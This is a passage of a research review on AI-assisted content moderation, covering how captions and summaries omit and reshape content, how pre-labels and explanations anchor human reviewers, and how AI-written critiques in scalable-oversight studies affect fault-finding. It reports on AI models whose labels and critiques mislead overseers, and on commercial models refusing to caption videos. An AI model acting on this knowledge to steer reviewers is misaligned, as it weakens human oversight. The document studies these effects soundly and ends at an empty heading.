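### How much do models leave out?

Moderation systems already use written descriptions of videos, and the descriptions omit a lot. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, in which one model captions each video and other models use the captions to decide which videos break the rules. The researchers argue that the captions also let people verify those decisions.

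Yang and colleagues measured how complete the captions were. They started from detailed descriptions that people had corrected, split these into single events, and marked the events that broke a rule, such as three men riding one motorcycle. Another model then checked whether a caption of up to 150 words mentioned each event.

Captions from ByteDance's own model mentioned 54% of the events that broke a rule, compared with 55% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For nudity and sexual abuse, GPT-4.1's captions mentioned 17%. Commercial models missed some events because they refused to describe the video, which happened in 12.9% of cases and left an empty caption. ByteDance's system also processes only sampled frames, so it can miss something that appears in a single frame.

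A caption that mentions one of three violations may still lead to the right verdict, so these figures don't mean that reviewers would miss half the harmful videos. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether people could judge the videos from the captions. The commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may omit less. But with captions that omit this much, a reviewer couldn't safely assume that a video is harmless just because its caption mentions nothing harmful.

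Summaries can also change the tone of a text. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. The overall sentiment changed in about 22% of cases. The most common change in the interviews was from negative to neutral, in 9% to 13% of summaries depending on the model. About 6% of summaries relied noticeably more on the beginning of the text than on the middle, which is a problem for a post that turns nasty halfway through. All four models were small or old even at the time, and another model classified the sentiment, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

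Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) showed 144 people simulated discussions and found that AI summaries of the arguments made polarized threads look balanced. They were studying political opinion, but such summaries could also mislead a moderator. For example, if twenty people insult one user, who replies twice, a summary that gives each side one sentence makes the harassment look like a disagreement.

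According to *The summary that ate the caveat*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found that models summarizing scientific research dropped qualifiers that limited the findings, and that prompts asking for accuracy made this worse. Qualifiers can be just as important in moderation, where "I'd hit him" and "I'd hit him if he broke into my house" may call for different verdicts.

### Do summaries change what readers decide?

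Alessa and colleagues' San Diego team later tested the effect on 70 people. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* reports that participants said they would buy a product 84% of the time after reading an AI summary and 52% after reading the original review. In one example, the summary of a headlamp review left out the stiff headband, the awkward charging port and the two stars the reviewer had taken off.

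Summaries have a smaller effect when readers can see other information. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Compared with seeing no summary, seeing one moved attitudes towards its position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is usually considered a small effect. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle.

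These experiments show that summaries influence people's judgments, but not that they make those judgments wrong, since there is no correct opinion about a headlamp. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, came closer to testing a misleading summary. They wrote opposite versions of Amazon's AI summaries of four products, for example changing "easy to use" to "difficult to use". Their 278 participants read a product description, then a summary and four customer reviews, with either the summary or the reviews first, and rated the product after each step. For half of the products, the summary contradicted the reviews.

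The summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either order, and when the two conflicted, people moved more towards the reviews. This suggests that if a system shows reviewers a summary first, reading the original can correct a misleading first impression.

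However, Wang and colleagues showed everyone the reviews. A moderator with a quota may read only the summary, especially if it sounds harmless. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) found in two experiments that people engaged less with a discussion when they had a summary of it (*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*). They studied ordinary users, though, and reviewers may feel a stronger duty to look at the original, as many of Park and colleagues' participants did.

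Reviewers may also not realize how much a summary has influenced them. In about 28% of the cases Wang and colleagues studied, the summary had changed a person's rating more than the reviews had, yet the person ranked the reviews as more helpful. Asking reviewers is therefore not enough for an employer to find out whether summaries are distorting their verdicts.

None of these experiments had people judge harmful posts from summaries alone. A useful trial would give one group of moderators the original posts, a second only summaries, and a third summaries with the option to open the originals. It would need to include many posts like the one about the hedge, where the summary is accurate but leaves out the sentence that breaks the rule. Otherwise moderators could score well because most summaries contain enough to decide the case.

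## What happens when reviewers see the model's label first?

A pre-label, unlike a summary, leaves the original in front of the reviewer. Someone who sees "hate speech, remove" above a comment can still read the whole comment and notice if the label is wrong. In experiments, though, people often adopt the model's label, especially on questions where reasonable people disagree, and they tend to feel more confident afterwards.

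A pre-label also offers reviewers little protection. They see as many harmful items as before, and the items are just as vivid, so the label can reduce exposure only if reviewers spend less time on each item.

### How a label changes the judgment

Suppose a reviewer sees the comment "Send them all back" with the pre-label "hate speech".

The model's label anchors reviewers by giving them a starting point. They ask whether a label such as "hate speech" is wrong, rather than which rule, if any, the comment breaks. A borderline comment rarely gives them a strong reason to reject the label.

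Agreeing is also easier than correcting. One click accepts the label, while rejecting it may mean choosing another category and writing a justification.

The label also affects what reviewers look for. If a post is labelled hateful, the reviewer looks for signs of hatred, finds them in "send them all back", and may miss that the next line mocks the politician who said it.

A little arithmetic shows what follows. Let h be the share of reviewers who would have chosen the model's label unprompted, and a the share of the others who adopt it once they see it:

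agreement with the label = h + a(1 − h)

Seeing the model's label first can make reviewers agree with it more often, whether or not it is right. If 60% of reviewers would have chosen the label anyway and half of the rest adopt it, agreement rises to 80%. Reviewers are not very good at adopting only the correct labels. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

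### How far people move towards the model

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the shift with 410 online workers, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, workers read 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about vaccines and the pandemic, and tagged each with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people tagged each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

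One group worked unaided. The other groups saw GPT-4's tags in one of three forms: a list of "suggested tags", the same list with a note that it came from AI, or tags already highlighted on the answer form.

When workers tagged without help, the majority chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had chosen. When they could see GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the suggestions were presented. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's tags when they worked unaided and on 38% when the tags were already highlighted. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

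The workers don't seem to have stopped paying attention. They answered about 12% of simple comprehension checks incorrectly, and suggestions did not detectably change this. Workers with suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they were no faster. Their groups averaged 66 to 79 seconds per quote, compared with 54 seconds for the unaided group, possibly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

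Suggestions also changed the overall findings. Unaided workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 quotes, while workers who saw GPT-4's list found it in 19. Similarly, if a model applies the label "harassment" too often and moderators accept it, a platform will overestimate how much harassment its users face.

It is harder to tell whether the workers were wrong to follow GPT-4, because the themes are open to interpretation and someone looking for 20 of them can easily overlook one that a model points out. Some of the changes were probably improvements. But GPT-4 and Llama, a model from Meta, agreed with each other more than either agreed with unaided people. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that models may understand some themes differently from people. If so, a platform can't rely on a second model to check whether the first was right.

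The quotes were not harmful, and the workers were not professionals. Moderators who know their rules well may resist suggestions better.

### A model marked against its own suggestions

Developers usually test a model by comparing its labels with people's. If those people saw the model's labels first, the test becomes circular.

Schroeder and colleagues measured how much this matters using the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's positive labels that are right:

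F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-4 averaged 0.47 and Llama 0.44, out of a perfect score of 1, when scored against the labels of people who worked unaided. Each model averaged 0.79 when scored against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The models' answers were the same in both tests, and only the human labels differed. For one theme, about trust in community organizations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

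A company can easily inflate a model's measured accuracy by accident if it asks moderators to approve or correct the model's labels, stores the results as the truth, and later tests the model against them. Tracking how often moderators overturn the model has a similar problem, because a low rate could mean either that the model is accurate or that moderators are following it.

Suppose unaided moderators would agree with a model on 70 of 100 posts. If they see its label first and adopt it on half of the other 30, its apparent accuracy rises to 85%. The platform might then decide the model can handle these posts alone, or train the next model on labels that repeat the first one's mistakes.

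### What makes people accept a wrong label

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task with definite answers. They showed 2,784 online workers tables from companies' emissions reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and asked whether the figure was right. The researchers wrote the statements and planted errors in some, so they could count both the errors that workers missed and the correct figures that workers rejected (over-correction).

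Half of the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. As expected, they rejected fewer figures than the other group did. They missed more errors but over-corrected less. They were right in 68% of their judgments, compared with 66% in the other group, but the researchers found no difference in accuracy after adjusting for workers' characteristics. In this task, the extra effort mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another, although the paper's abstract presents it as harmful.

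In moderation, missing a threat and removing a harmless post can have very different consequences. If reviewers must write a justification to remove a post but not to leave it up, they will probably miss more threats. If they must justify keeping a post that the model labeled for removal, they will probably remove more harmless ones. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide whether the model is right and another supply the correction, so that nobody saves work by agreeing.

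Workers' accuracy also correlated with their attitudes to AI. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had completed a survey about AI and automation. Sceptics over-corrected more than enthusiasts but missed fewer errors, and they were more accurate overall. The correlation doesn't show that attitudes caused the difference, and more than half of the workers had not taken the survey. Still, it is a reason not to rely only on a model's developers to check its labels, since they probably think well of AI.

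A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers had no clear effect. Whether the AI's first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong also made no difference, so workers did not simply form an early opinion of the AI and stick to it. But ten tables may be too few to show how trust develops, and a moderator may see a model's labels thousands of times.

How often workers caught an error depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to spot. A moderation model will often make this last kind of mistake, such as applying a rule against threats to an obvious joke. But every worker saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors people would have made by themselves.

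### Explanations can make a wrong label more persuasive

Platforms often show a reason along with a label, in the hope that reviewers will notice when the reason is bad. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues tested this on political news in *The Explanation Makes Sense* (2026). In their study, 124 people each read three short news items and judged whether each item leaned left, right or neither way. They then saw a GPT model's label with an explanation and judged again.

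No one can say for certain which way a news item leans, so the researchers compared people's answers with the leaning that AllSides, an organization that rates media bias, assigns to the item's publisher.

| | Matched the publisher's leaning before seeing the AI's label | Matched it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI's label matched it too (184 judgments) | 68% | 76% |
| AI's label did not (188 judgments) | 26% | 18% |
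| All 372 judgments | 47% | 47% |

Nineteen judgments changed to match the publisher's leaning, and 19 that had matched it no longer did, so there was no net gain. Yet participants' confidence rose from 5.3 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale, by almost the same amount whether or not the AI's label matched the publisher's leaning. Agreement among participants also rose, from 0.18 to 0.28 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An employer looking at these numbers would see a more confident and consistent team, even though its answers matched the publisher's leaning no more often than before.

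Longer explanations were more persuasive. People changed 20% of their answers after reading three bullet points and 7.5% after reading a single sentence. The two versions sometimes gave the same article different labels, but the gap remained when Wang and colleagues excluded those articles.

The publisher's usual leaning is a crude guide to the leaning of a snippet of about 77 words, so some of the changes counted as wrong may have been reasonable. Everyone saw the AI's label, so there was no comparison group to check whether a second reading alone would have changed some answers. People also answered before they saw the label, and they kept 86% of their answers. They might have followed the model more often if they had seen its label first.

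Fact-checkers face a similar risk. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw a model's judgments with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters when the model was wrong.

### One suggested label or arguments for several

The most direct evidence about harmful content comes from people reporting illegal posts. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report posts and explain why they think the posts are illegal. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, gave 450 people in Germany a simulated feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. Participants had to choose the law that each illegal post broke, such as the ban on hate speech or on incitement to crime.

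A third of the participants worked unaided. Another third saw one law already highlighted, with a short reason. The rest saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected. In both groups with AI help, the AI favoured the right law for one illegal post and the wrong law for the other.

| | One highlighted law | Arguments for and against several |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
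| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The highlighted label may have helped reviewers slightly when it was right, though chance could explain that difference. When it was wrong, reviewers scored 28 percentage points lower than they did with the balanced arguments. Scores fell most when the wrong label was nearly right, such as "incitement" for a post that was hate speech.

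Which design works better overall depends on how often the model is wrong. If e is its error rate, the two are equally accurate when:

4.7 × (1 − e) = 28 × e, so e ≈ 14%

By this rough estimate, the single label gives more correct answers only if the model is wrong less than about one time in seven. A good model may well be wrong less often than that on ordinary posts, but probably not on the difficult posts that platforms send to human reviewers.

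The balanced arguments didn't improve the explanations that participants wrote. The AI's arguments for some of the other laws were thin or were placeholder text, which may have affected participants' choices. The participants were ordinary users who each judged two illegal posts and had plenty of time.

### A cue about what earlier raters missed

A model can also point to something relevant without giving a verdict. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this for conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. A group of human raters had already labelled each conversation, and the model looked for evidence not reflected in their label.

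The researchers defined the value of a cue as the accuracy it could add for an ideal decision-maker:

value of a cue = best possible accuracy with the label and the cue − best possible accuracy with the label alone

First, a language model listed features of the conversations, such as "promotes violence" or "offers safe alternative". A statistical model then estimated which features helped predict the right answer once the earlier label was known. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to mention only those features.

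In a test of the cues, 232 online workers judged whether the chatbot's last reply in each of 28 conversations was toxic. They always saw the earlier raters' label. For seven conversations, they saw only this label, and 49.8% of their answers were correct. For another seven, they also saw a second model's verdict, "toxic" or "not toxic", and scored 48.2%. With a cue (a short excerpt and a one-sentence explanation), they scored 60.9%. With a description of the conversation's features, written without regard to what the earlier raters had missed, they scored 48.0%.

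The direct verdict didn't help, even though it contained at least as much useful information as the cue. This is encouraging because it suggests that people made better use of a reason they could check against the conversation.

However, the low scores are puzzling. The researchers drew the conversations at random from DICES, a public dataset, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of all the dataset's raters. The label participants saw came from one demographic group, college-educated millennial Asian women. Across the whole dataset, that group's label matched the majority about 85% of the time, so anyone who copied it should have scored about that. But participants did no better than a coin toss, and Guo and colleagues don't explain why. Without an explanation, the 11-point gain is weak evidence about how cues would help moderators who are already much more accurate.

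The scoring also favours the cues, because participants were marked against the majority's verdict, which the researchers had trained the model to predict. Participants may therefore have learned from the cues what most raters consider toxic. A participant who disagreed with the majority for good reasons would have counted as wrong.

### What disagreement among reviewers is for

Two reviewers may disagree about a post because one of them misread it, or because they read it the same way but set different thresholds for the label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset in which raters labelled social media posts and highlighted the words that led to their choice. It focused on posts where raters disagreed about whether the content was hateful or merely offensive.

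It measured the overlap between two raters' highlights by dividing the number of words both had marked by the number at least one had marked. In 73% of the pairs who chose different labels, this overlap was at least 0.3, and some pairs had marked exactly the same words. Those raters had noticed the same evidence but disagreed about how serious it was.

This kind of disagreement is useful to a platform because it can show that a rule is unclear or that a post should go to someone more senior. It may also show that people from the group a post attacks see it differently from everyone else. Better guidelines won't necessarily remove the disagreement. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) notes that raters of German hate speech often disagree even with detailed instructions.

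Developers can use disagreement too. None of the three training methods in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* made a model accurate on the borderline posts, but one produced a model that was suitably uncertain about them. A platform could use that uncertainty to decide which posts to send to a human reviewer.

Showing reviewers the model's label first can hide their disagreement. Suppose five reviewers work unaided, and three call a post hateful while two do not. Now suppose they see the model's label first, and each person who would have disagreed with it has a 50% chance of adopting it. If the label is "hateful", the vote becomes unanimous a quarter of the time, and a contested post looks clear-cut. If the label is "not hateful", one switch among the three is enough to change the majority, which happens seven times out of eight (1 − 0.5³). On closely contested posts, the model's label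 would usually determine the outcome, even though the record would show five human votes.

Employers often treat high agreement as a sign that labels are reliable. With pre-labels, it may only mean that everyone saw the same suggestion.

A model's hints don't always raise agreement between reviewers. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), annotators looked for hate in posts that combined pictures with text. Their agreement was 0.59 with a model's hints and 0.57 without them on 500 new posts, measured by kappa, a statistic on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers concluded that the hints had a negligible effect. But kappa measures whether people agree with each other, so it could stay the same while all of them moved towards the model. The annotators had also worked with hints before working without them, so they may have learned to judge as the model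 did.

There is a reasonable objection to valuing disagreement among moderators. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, point out that a platform has to make a single decision about each post. They treat the platform's policy as determining the right answer, so a moderator who ignores it because of a personal view is making a mistake. But a platform can make one decision and still record how its reviewers split, provided they formed their views independently.

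### When highlights save time

Calabrese and colleagues also provide the best evidence in favour of pre-labels. They had 25 professional moderators from Snapchat each judge 2,400 posts, most of them hateful. For a third of the posts, the moderators saw only the text. For another third, they also saw the policy rule that the post supposedly broke. For the rest, they saw the relevant words highlighted and tagged. In "immigrants are parasites", for instance, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanizing comparison.

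The highlights saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time. The policy rule saved no time, and most moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt. Neither measurably changed accuracy, and 84% of the moderators preferred the highlights.

The researchers also included mistakes in the help. One post in ten broke no rule but came with help indicating that it did, and another one in ten was hateful but came with the wrong explanation. Even on these posts, the moderators were no less accurate than without help. There are several plausible reasons why this result is much better than those in the studies of online workers. The moderators were experienced, they had only two answers to choose from, and the highlights marked words they could check at a glance. The researchers had also told them to judge the post, not the explanation.

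A moderator who reviews 1,000 posts a day would save about 22 minutes at this rate, but would still read every hateful post. Calabrese and colleagues measured speed and accuracy but did not measure distress.

The highlights were also better than a model of the time could have produced. People had written the explanations, and the researchers edited the planted mistakes to make them less obvious. They did this because the best published system for generating such explanations scored only about 53% F1. Current models are probably much better, but a platform would have to test its own.

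The experiment also never showed the Snapchat moderators a hateful post in which the model had highlighted nothing, though this may be the error that matters most. Every mistake it included was a false alarm or a wrong explanation for a post that really was hateful. In practice, a model will miss some hateful posts entirely, and a moderator who has learned to look for highlights may read those posts less carefully.

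## Do AI-written critiques help people find more faults?

AI-written critiques have helped people find more faults in summaries and computer code. A critique explains what is wrong with a passage, whereas a highlight only shows a reviewer which words matter. However, people who use critiques also report more faults that aren't there, and researchers have rarely tested whether people's final verdicts improve.

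### Why a critique might help

Finding a mistake in a long calculation can take an hour, but checking a claim that line 12 needs a minus sign takes seconds. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to AI. A person may be unable to check all of a long or technical AI answer but still able to check one specific complaint about it. Critiques are therefore a method of scalable oversight, which aims to let people judge AI outputs that are too difficult or too numerous to check unaided.

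Checking a critique is quicker than searching for faults, but only for the faults the critique mentions. Confirming that one line is wrong doesn't show that the rest are right. Some false complaints are also hard to dismiss. If a critique claims that an innocent-looking phrase is a coded insult on an obscure forum, the reviewer may need longer to check the claim than to read the post.

### Flaws in summaries

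Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write summaries and criticize them. People wrote critiques of the model's summaries and marked which of its own critiques were helpful, and the model learned to imitate both the critiques and the judgments. One critique pointed out that a summary had set a story in a medieval kingdom instead of a video game.

In the experiment, people read summaries of long passages and listed as many flaws as they could find. Some worked alone. Others saw up to eight critiques from the model, with those it rated most helpful first, and could adopt any of them with a click and edit the wording. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, including some with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw.

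| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which people found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Planted flaws that people found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of people's criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Overall, people found about 50% more flaws with the critiques. The results for planted flaws are the best evidence, because the researchers knew what people should have found. The improvement for these flaws was 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 4 to 32.

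The share of criticisms that were valid barely changed, but people made more criticisms, so they also made more invalid ones. Based on the figures in the table, invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per misleading summary. Most of the additional flaws people found were minor, though some were serious, and most were things the summary had left out.

People edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. They also gave the model's summaries lower scores, an average of 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6 without help. The lower scores may have been more accurate, but we can't tell from this experiment. Moderators also have to recognize when nothing is wrong, whereas Saunders and colleagues had asked people to look for flaws, and their model produced critiques even when a summary was perfect.

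### Bugs in code

Two years later, another OpenAI team trained a critic called CriticGPT to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the training in four steps:

1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to ChatGPT's code and describes it as if reporting it in a code review.
2. Models write critiques of the altered code. The contractor rates whether each critique mentions the bug, whether it invents problems, and how good it is overall.
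3. The researchers train another model, called a reward model, to predict the overall ratings.
4. They adjust the critic so that it writes critiques to which the reward model gives high scores.

Planting bugs makes the ratings more reliable, because the contractor knows about at least one real fault. Without a known bug, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. The team also asked contractors to plant bugs that an existing critic sometimes missed, so that the new critic would learn to find difficult bugs.

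The researchers then compared CriticGPT with contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes to review each piece of code. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors working alone. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because contractors wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries.

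Other contractors worked with CriticGPT's critique already in their answer form, where they could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own. They deleted comments fairly often but seldom added any. Their reviews covered more of the serious problems than those of unaided contractors, but no more than CriticGPT's own. The main benefit of including a person was that these teams invented fewer bugs and made fewer trivial complaints than CriticGPT did alone, though they still did both more often than unaided contractors.

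On bugs that ChatGPT had made in ordinary use, raters who didn't know who had written the reviews preferred CriticGPT's to an unaided contractor's 62.8% of the time. They preferred reviews by a contractor working with CriticGPT to an unaided contractor's 60.4% of the time. This difference is within the margin of error, so raters had no clear preference for reviews that a person had helped to write. But for a given level of thoroughness, the teams of contractor and critic invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone did at any setting.

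### Do people reach better verdicts?

McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which involved no code. When the critic reported a problem, other contractors reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating.

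This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, so those answers were already more likely to be bad. Some contractors may also have agreed with a critique because it was persuasive, whether or not it was right.

In the team's most direct test of people's judgment, contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working one of two solutions to a difficult programming problem, without running the code. Critiques of both solutions didn't significantly help, because the bugs were too hard for the critic, which was an early version. Critiques may therefore be least useful for faults that are hard to find, where people most need help.

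*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that if criticizing an answer is easier than producing one, criticizing a critique may be easier still. In its experiments, 32 graduates, most of them experienced data labellers, answered multiple-choice exam questions. At the lowest level, a person answered the question unaided. At the next, a person saw two earlier answers with their reasoning before deciding. Higher levels added two critiques of those answers, and then two critiques of the critiques. The outcome measured at every level was whether the person's verdict was correct.

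The table shows how often people chose the right answer and how long each person took. The questions in the last two rows were harder, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B model wrote the answers and critiques people saw.

| Test and source of earlier work | Answering unaided | Seeing two answers | Seeing two critiques as well | Seeing critiques of critiques as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading, people | 49%, 18 min | 58%, 17 min | 61%, 16 min | 67%, 14 min |
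| Maths, people | 66%, 15 min | 83%, 15 min | 91%, 15 min | 94%, 14 min |
| English reading, Qwen | 34%, 22 min | 67%, 17 min | 64%, 15 min | 72%, 17 min |
| Maths, Qwen | 44%, 23 min | 69%, 25 min | 70%, 21 min | 66%, 23 min |

When people judged other people's work, each level of critique improved accuracy, and time mostly held steady or fell. But each higher level also draws on more people's work. Someone who sees two answers and two critiques has the work of four other people to draw on, so a fair comparison is a majority vote among five people who answer separately. In maths, accuracy was 91% with critiques of this kind and 82% with the vote. Across all five tests in the study, critiques beat voting by between one and about six questions out of 64.

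The gains were less steady when the earlier work came from AI. Most of the improvement came simply from seeing the model's answers, as expected when the model is better at the test than the person. Wen and colleagues also used a smaller Qwen model, and in three of the four combinations of model and test, people did slightly worse at the highest level than at the one below.

Small models were poor at criticizing their own work. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was given two wrong answers to a difficult question, it found the correct answer about 1% of the time. Today's models are far more capable, but a critic may still miss the same faults as the model it checks.

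### When the critic is right for the wrong reason

A critic can correctly report that something is wrong and still misidentify the fault. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets to test for this. They cover medicine, maths and science, programming, law, and the constructed language Lojban, and some subjects appear in more than one dataset. Each dataset contains long answers or arguments that experts have checked, and most include a description or location of the error.

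The researchers scored models separately on recognizing a flawed answer and on naming the flaw. GPT-4o was about as good as the best models at recognizing flawed answers to graduate-level science questions, but much worse at naming the flaws. Saunders and colleagues had noticed a similar gap in 2022, when their models could often tell that a summary was poor without explaining why.

People also struggle to recognize and describe faults. In the medical dataset, for which the researchers mostly chose questions that GPT-4 got wrong, a clinician recognized 44% of the flawed answers and correctly described the error in 34% of those tested. Programmers had particular trouble with arguments that used faulty reasoning to reach the right conclusion about a piece of code. Their description of the fault matched the reference 26% of the time, compared with 60% when the conclusion was wrong. Part of the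 gap may reflect disagreement about what the fault was.

An AI can often reach the right verdict with a flawed argument. Programmers found problems in half of the 648 arguments GPT-4 gave for correct verdicts on code. In moderation, a critique might correctly say that a post breaks the rules but cite a harmless word as a slur and miss a threat in the next sentence. A reviewer who accepted this critique would remove the post but record the violation as an insult, so nobody would warn the person being threatened. A reviewer who noticed that the word was harmless might reject the critique and leave the threat online.

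Recchia and colleagues tested models and experts separately, so their results don't show how well people judge with a critic's help. A trial of people working with a critic could use their datasets to check whether people understood the fault, as well as whether they reached the right verdict.

### The cost of catching more

A critic that makes more complaints will usually catch more real faults and invent more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining CriticGPT. The system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest total:

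score = reward model's rating + bonus × number of passages criticized

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which tend to be more thorough but also contain more invented bugs and trivial complaints. The researchers didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

The right balance also depends on how many items are harmless. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 posts in a queue are harmful. A reviewer accepts every correct critique and a quarter of the invented ones, and finds nothing else.

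| | Cautious critic | Aggressive critic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts correctly criticized | 70 | 90 |
| Harmless posts with an invented violation | 20 | 180 |
| Critiques to check | 90 | 270 |
| Harmless posts wrongly removed | 5 | 45 |

The aggressive critic catches 20 more harmful posts, but the reviewer has to check three times as many critiques and removes 40 more harmless posts. This trade-off may be worthwhile for threats of violence but not for mild insults.

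OpenAI's later code reviewer weighs these costs explicitly. In Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the value of a comment depends on the chance p that it is right, the benefit S of catching the fault, the cost V of checking the comment, and the cost F of a false alarm:

value = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

The comment is worth showing when this is positive, which means:

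p > (V + F) ÷ (S + F)

Suppose checking a report carries a burden of 1 unit, and a false alarm adds 4. If catching a threat has a benefit of 20 units, the critic should report a possible threat when it is more than 21% sure. If catching an insult has a benefit of 5, it should be more than 56% sure. For harmful material, the burden of checking also includes the distress of looking. If this raises the burden from 1 to 3, the threshold for a threat rises to 29%. Nobody can reliably quantify that distress, but leaving it out is equivalent to setting it at zero.

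Trębacz and colleagues let their AI code reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Engineers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the tool's comments. This suggests that many comments were useful, though people can also act on a wrong comment or ignore a right one. The team warns that engineers could treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe. Moderators could make the same mistake with posts that have no highlights.

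### What the 2026 studies add

AI critics have improved a lot since these experiments, but research on the people who use them has progressed more slowly. Much of the new work is about peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so using several critics could help a great deal. But Litvak didn't count false complaints, which would also add up across systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, created by deleting information from a paper. The AI critic in Saunders and colleagues' study was good at finding omissions, but it could compare the summary with the original passage,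 which a critic that reads only a summary of a post couldn't do.

The AI conference AAAI tried AI reviews on real submissions and surveyed participants. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality, but found them more likely to overemphasize minor issues. About 49% agreed that the AI had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. The survey collected opinions, many from people whose papers were under review, so it can't establish whether the decisions improved.

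*ExCritique* (2026), a controlled study, found that people spotted more bad AI explanations with a new tool that displayed the explanations visually than with a simpler tool. People had to find the faults themselves, so the study didn't test AI-written critiques.

A better trial is planned. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a randomized pilot in which 50 students will each complete a review. Half will then see AI feedback, while the others continue unaided for the same length of time. The researchers will count the major problems that students find, the false ones they report, and the correct judgments they abandon.

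A very small study illustrates why that last measure matters. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) gave four researchers the same ChatGPT critique of a paper that a conference had rejected. The critique listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score. The four researchers scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. On the conference's scale, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it.

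Wang and colleagues suggest that the detailed critique may have anchored everyone's scores near the middle. With only one paper and four people, the result could easily be chance. The original reviewers were also different people, and they gave their scores after the paper's authors had replied to them. But if the effect is real, a shared critique could hide disagreement among reviewers even if it proposed no verdict.

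All four participants found the task easier than an ordinary review, and only two opened the paper. One of those two thought the critique had made their own review worse and worried that it might be biased. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to check its own critique, it found no faults.

### What carries over to harmful material

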